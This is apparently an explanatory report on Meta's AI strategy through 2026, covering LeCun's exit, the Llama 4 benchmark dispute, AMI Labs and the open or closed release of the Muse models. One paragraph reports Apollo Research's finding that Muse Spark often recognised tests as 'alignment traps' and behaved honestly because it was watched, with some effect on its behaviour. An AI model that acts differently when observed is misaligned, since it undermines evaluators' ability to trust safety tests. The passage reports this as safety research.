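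Wang's authority may have mattered more for what LeCun could say in public. LeCun said he was sure that many people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex", would prefer him not to tell the world that LLMs were a dead end, but he refused to change his mind just "because some dude thinks I'm wrong". His "perhaps" suggests he was guessing about Wang. Still, this was a problem for both sides because Meta was paying enormous sums to recruit people to build LLMs while its most famous scientist was advising young researchers to "absolutely not work on LLMs".

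Wang said in May 2026 that the two had since met. That suggests they were at least on speaking terms, though they may or may not have settled their differences.

### His account of the Llama 4 benchmarks

LeCun also told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare models. According to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*, these were different versions of Maverick and Scout, the two models Meta released. Many outside testers who repeated the tests could not match Meta's figures.

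Ahmad Al-Dahle, who was in charge of generative AI at Meta, had attributed such gaps to differences between the cloud services running the models, according to the news aggregator Particle News. That could explain why the same model gave better answers on one service than on another, but not the LMArena ranking, for which Meta had submitted a version of Maverick that it never released.

LeCun was a senior insider passing on what he knew about his colleagues' work. According to Gizmodo, he had said in October 2025 that he had almost no involvement in the Llama models, which came from another department. Landymore's article conflicts with this, since Landymore writes that Zuckerberg had pressed "LeCun's unit" to speed up and that this led to Llama 4's failure. LeCun had a grievance against the strategy his colleagues served, but his account is still credible on this point because it fits the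 comparisons that LMArena published. It does not support the more serious accusation that Meta trained Llama 4 on the test questions.

According to LeCun, Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved, and "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization". CNBC had relied on unnamed sources when it linked Cox's loss of the unit to Llama 4. LeCun, who had reported to Cox, gave much the same account on the record, though his quoted remarks do not mention Cox.

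### Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs

LeCun named his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), after his research programme. It is based in Paris, and its chief executive is Alex LeBrun, an entrepreneur who had worked under LeCun at FAIR. LeCun became executive chairman and told the Financial Times that he was "too disorganized" and too old to run a company day to day.

AMI raised about $1 billion in March 2026, according to *Meta's ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on* (Oreskovic, 2026) in Fortune. The investors included Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota and Jeff Bezos's investment firm, according to Global Finance. This is a very large first round for a start-up, but Meta paid about 14 times as much for its stake in Scale AI.

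AMI was still at the research stage that spring. LeCun had forecast "baby" versions of its systems within a year and full-scale ones a few years later, so the first deadline had barely arrived by December 2026. AMI also had a New York office by October, when Forlini (2026) interviewed LeCun around the corner from it for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

His break with Meta was not complete. He told MIT Technology Review that Meta could well be AMI's first client, according to *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*. The article also reported that Laurent Solly, who had stepped down as Meta's vice-president for Europe in December, would join AMI. He became its chief operating officer.

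LeCun also predicted that many more people would leave Meta. Small (2026) reported this in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*, under a headline warning that Wang would trigger an exodus. But LeCun made the prediction while describing how Zuckerberg had sidelined the GenAI unit after Llama 4, so it was mainly about the people who had built the old models. A few people moving to AMI is not enough to confirm this prediction, and its accuracy is hard to judge without a count of who left the GenAI unit. The headline's broader prediction looks wrong, because by October 2026 several times as many researchers reported to Wang as had worked in TBD Lab a year earlier.

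## Did Meta move from open to closed models?

Meta has only partly moved from open to closed models. It let anyone download its flagship Llama models, but since April 2026 it has kept its strongest model closed. It has also released two less capable models with open weights, including a large one that was only a few months old when Meta released its weights. The December 2025 reports were right about the flagship, but there was little in them to suggest that Meta would keep opening other models.

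### From Zuckerberg's 2024 case to his 2025 warning

Meta launched Llama in February 2023 and used the model's open weights to set itself apart from rivals, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*. Outside developers could modify the models, which gave Meta influence over the field even while other companies earned more by selling access to theirs. In a July 2024 blog post, Zuckerberg acknowledged that several companies were building leading closed models, but wrote that "open source is quickly closing the gap".

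A year later he was more guarded. In July 2025, three months after Llama 4's poor reception, he said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". CNBC reported the same month that MSL's leaders and expensive recruits had questioned the open approach and preferred to build a more powerful proprietary model. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's "position on open source AI is unchanged". CNBC did not name Wang when it mentioned the report again in December, but as head of MSL he was presumably among the leaders it meant.

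### The December reports about Avocado

CNBC and Bloomberg reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that TBD Lab's new model, code-named Avocado, might be closed. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) added that Zuckerberg was turning the company toward a model that customers pay to use. Neither outlet described the decision as final. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* was more definite, saying that Meta was expected to launch Avocado as a closed model.

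The reports gave three motives, of which revenue was the simplest. If anyone can download a model, any cloud company can run it and charge for it, so its developer has little left to sell. Keegan and Molla noted that a proprietary model would make it easier for Meta to charge for AI services.

According to The Decoder's summary, the open approach lost support inside Meta after Llama 4 disappointed. The weak model also left Meta with less goodwill among developers to protect, though its weakness alone was not a reason to close the next one.

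The third reason was DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model had incorporated pieces of Llama's architecture. CNBC's sources said this upset some people at Meta. This reason is the least convincing of the three, because Meta had described Llama's design in public papers, and withholding a new model's weights would not stop a competitor from copying a published design.

Bloomberg's sources said Meta's TBD Lab also used other companies' models to train Avocado, partly by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. For example, developers might collect an existing model's answers to many maths problems and train the new model to produce similar ones. The lab reportedly used Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, all open-weight models. So Meta was relying on rivals' open-weight models to build one it might not share, which makes the complaint about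 DeepSeek harder to take seriously.

Keegan and Molla pointed out that using a Chinese model could complicate sales for national security work. The Decoder noted the tension between using one and Zuckerberg's earlier warnings about Chinese censorship. Neither summary includes a reply from Meta or specifies how much of the training relied on these models.

Avocado was also running late, by some accounts. CNBC's sources said that many employees had expected it before the end of 2025 and that Meta now planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. Bloomberg's sources expected it in the spring. Meta said training was going "according to plan" and there had been "no meaningful timing changes". Both versions could be true if the earlier date was only what staff had hoped for.

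### Muse Spark, April to July 2026

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) does not mention the name Avocado, but Muse Spark was almost certainly the same model. It was MSL's first release, and it was a closed model that came out in the spring, as the December reports had suggested.

People could use Muse Spark on Meta's AI website and app, and selected partners got a private preview of its API. Fortune (2026) observed that this made it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals were selling, since most outside developers could not buy access. Meta said it hoped to open future versions. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

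Muse Spark was a clear technical recovery from Llama 4. Meta said its new training methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. With several agents running in parallel, Muse Spark scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Meta admitted that the model was weaker at coding and long autonomous tasks.

Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, tested a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the launch. The model recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed. In its reasoning it often called the test scenarios "alignment traps" and treated the fact that it was under test as a reason to act honestly. A model that does this may behave differently in ordinary use. Meta followed up and found early signs that this awareness affected behaviour in a small subset of alignment tests, none of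 which involved hazardous capabilities. It decided that this was not a reason to delay the release.

Meta began selling access in July with an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, which Zuckerberg promoted for its "very low cost". Fortune (2026) reported that it trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one coding leaderboard. By then Meta was charging for a closed model, the approach Bloomberg's sources had described seven months earlier.

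### Muse Glimmer and Zuckerberg's essay

On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights. It has 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Meta's engineers compressed it to under 20 gigabytes so that it could run on a personal computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Latent Space (2026) reported that Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use with few conditions. This time Meta had distilled the model from one of its own, Muse Spark.

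The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, "The Future Is for Everyone". He argued that a few companies should not control powerful AI and wrote, "Rather than centralizing superintelligence, we should distribute it." He opposed restrictions on foreign open models and wanted American ones to be the best in the world. He also defended distillation while OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying the US government for help against rivals who used it on a large scale.

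The argument suited Meta's position. Chinese start-ups had released strong open models in July, and Muse Spark trailed the leading American models. A company that is behind gives up less revenue by sharing its model than the leader would, and it also gains a political argument. Zuckerberg may still have been sincere, since he had defended open models for years.

Journalists disagreed about what Meta had promised. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, called Glimmer "nearly identical" to Muse Spark and said that Muse Spark would remain closed. Nolan reported that Meta planned to open Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Meta showed in October that Nolan was right. According to the published sizes, Muse Spark 1.2 also has about 27 times as many parameters as Glimmer, which makes "nearly identical"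 hard to defend.

### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

The Muse agent app came out in the United States on 8 September. It became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store and passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to figures Witman cited from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Despite the app's popularity, Meta still lacked a model that could compete with the best.

Meta released a new model on 12 October. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full matched or beat the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on a range of benchmarks Meta posted. Meta developed them under the code name Watermelon and trained them at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data centre.

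After the Llama 4 affair, Meta had reason to show that it had not simply tuned its models for well-known tests. In its announcement of Muse Wonder, Meta compared scores on the kinds of task the team had targeted late in training with scores on kinds it had not. Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3, predicted. Meta attributed this to a larger and stronger base model.

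On launch day, Meta would not say whether it would open any of the Wonder models. Wang told Axios, "We're still committed to open source," and pointed to Glimmer. Nine days later, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Wang had cited security and performance. The security argument has some force because anyone who downloads a model can try to train its safeguards away, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

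Meta kept its August promise on 15 October, three days after launching Wonder. The model it released was Muse Spark 1.2, according to the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. It can take in about a million tokens, or word fragments, at once. It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers working together, and several cloud companies offer it to customers. Many developers can use it for free, but its licence limits commercial use and is stricter than Glimmer's.

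The word "US" in Meta's title matters, because some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

### Did Meta return to openness?

The table shows how Meta had released its main Muse language models by late October 2026, when both Wonder models were still closed.

| Model | Released | Who can use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Users of Meta's AI app and website; selected partners | Closed |
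| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Paying developers as well | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Anyone, under Apache 2.0 | Open |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | Anyone since 15 October, with limits on commercial use | Open since 15 October |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Developers, through Meta's interface and its coding tool, Muse Code | Closed |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Muse Code subscribers | Closed |

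Much of the August coverage described Meta as leaving open models and then returning to them. Nolan's headline had Meta embracing open models "again", and Ars Technica called the announcement a reboot of a "struggling AI strategy" in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). This account is partly right, since MSL released no Muse models that outsiders could download for four months, then released two within about nine weeks.

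But the dates fit better if Meta now keeps its best model closed and opens older or smaller ones. When Meta promised in August to open Muse Spark 1.2, it was the best model the company was selling. Releasing the weights then would have been a return to its Llama policy. Instead, Meta waited until it had launched something better, and by then it also had Muse Spark 1.3. The delay may have had a technical cause, since Meta gave the open version extra safety training. Still, the public could not download Meta's strongest available model at any point between April and late October.

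This is close to what Google and OpenAI do when they release Gemma and gpt-oss but keep their flagship models closed. It also roughly matches Zuckerberg's July 2025 comments about choosing carefully what to open. A spokesperson's statement that month that Meta's position was "unchanged" now looks less accurate. If Meta opens Muse Wonder once it has a successor, the public will be getting Meta's best work after a delay; otherwise, Muse Spark Open may turn out to have been an exception.

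### The cost of catching up

Meta's spending gave it a strong reason to sell its best model. Its capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025. In October 2026, it narrowed its forecast for the year to $135–145 billion, from a range that began at $130 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. The new midpoint is almost twice the 2025 figure.

Zuckerberg committed much of this money before he knew how the models would turn out. On Cheeky Pint he recalled that at the end of 2025 the company was about to write a cheque for "$100 billion, $200 billion" although "We haven't seen the models yet." He was speaking loosely, but the actual budget is of that order. This spending explains why Li, the finance chief, was warning Wang around then that the model had to work.

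The strain was visible by the third quarter of 2026. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell to minus $2.1 billion from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Operating profit fell 37%, mainly because Meta took a charge of about $10 billion to settle claims by US states over teenagers' safety. Without that charge, operating profit would have risen.

Gerut also reported that Meta would create a new class of stock and move investment from Reality Labs to help pay for AI. By Meta's own account, then, money was moving in the same direction a year after the New York Times reported the $2 billion request to Bosworth in 2025, though this does not confirm that request.

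Meta has designed the access terms for Wonder to bring in some revenue. Developers reach it through Meta's interface, only subscribers to Muse Code get the stronger version, and subscribers to the Muse app are to get Wonder before other users. An open release would let other companies sell the same model. But an analyst at S&P Global wrote shortly before the October results that investors still wanted to know how Meta's spending would turn into returns.

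### How Muse Wonder changed views of Wang

In August, before the app and Muse Wonder came out, Nolan wrote that Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Fried called Wonder a "major milestone" in Meta's effort to catch up, and Witman described how Wang had "won Mark Zuckerberg’s trust". The Wall Street Journal also credited Wang with making Meta competitive again. In Meta (2026), the company's third-quarter results, Zuckerberg called Wonder "our first frontier model", implicitly conceding that Muse Spark had not been one.

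Wang had promised Zuckerberg a lab that could reach the frontier, and about 16 months after he was hired, the lab released a model that competed there. The release makes the doubts some staff voiced in 2025 about whether he was out of his depth look much weaker, but it does not address their complaints about how he managed people.

Investors' opinions are harder to judge. Meta's shares had risen 6% on the day it released Muse Spark, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), although that model trailed its rivals. They rose more than 5% in after-hours trading on 21 October, nine days after the launch of Wonder. Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) credited AI in its headline, but Meta had just reported revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26% and above analysts' expectations. Gerut attributed the rise to both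 that growth and the popularity of the new AI tools. The rise is therefore better evidence of confidence in Meta than of a changed opinion of Wang.
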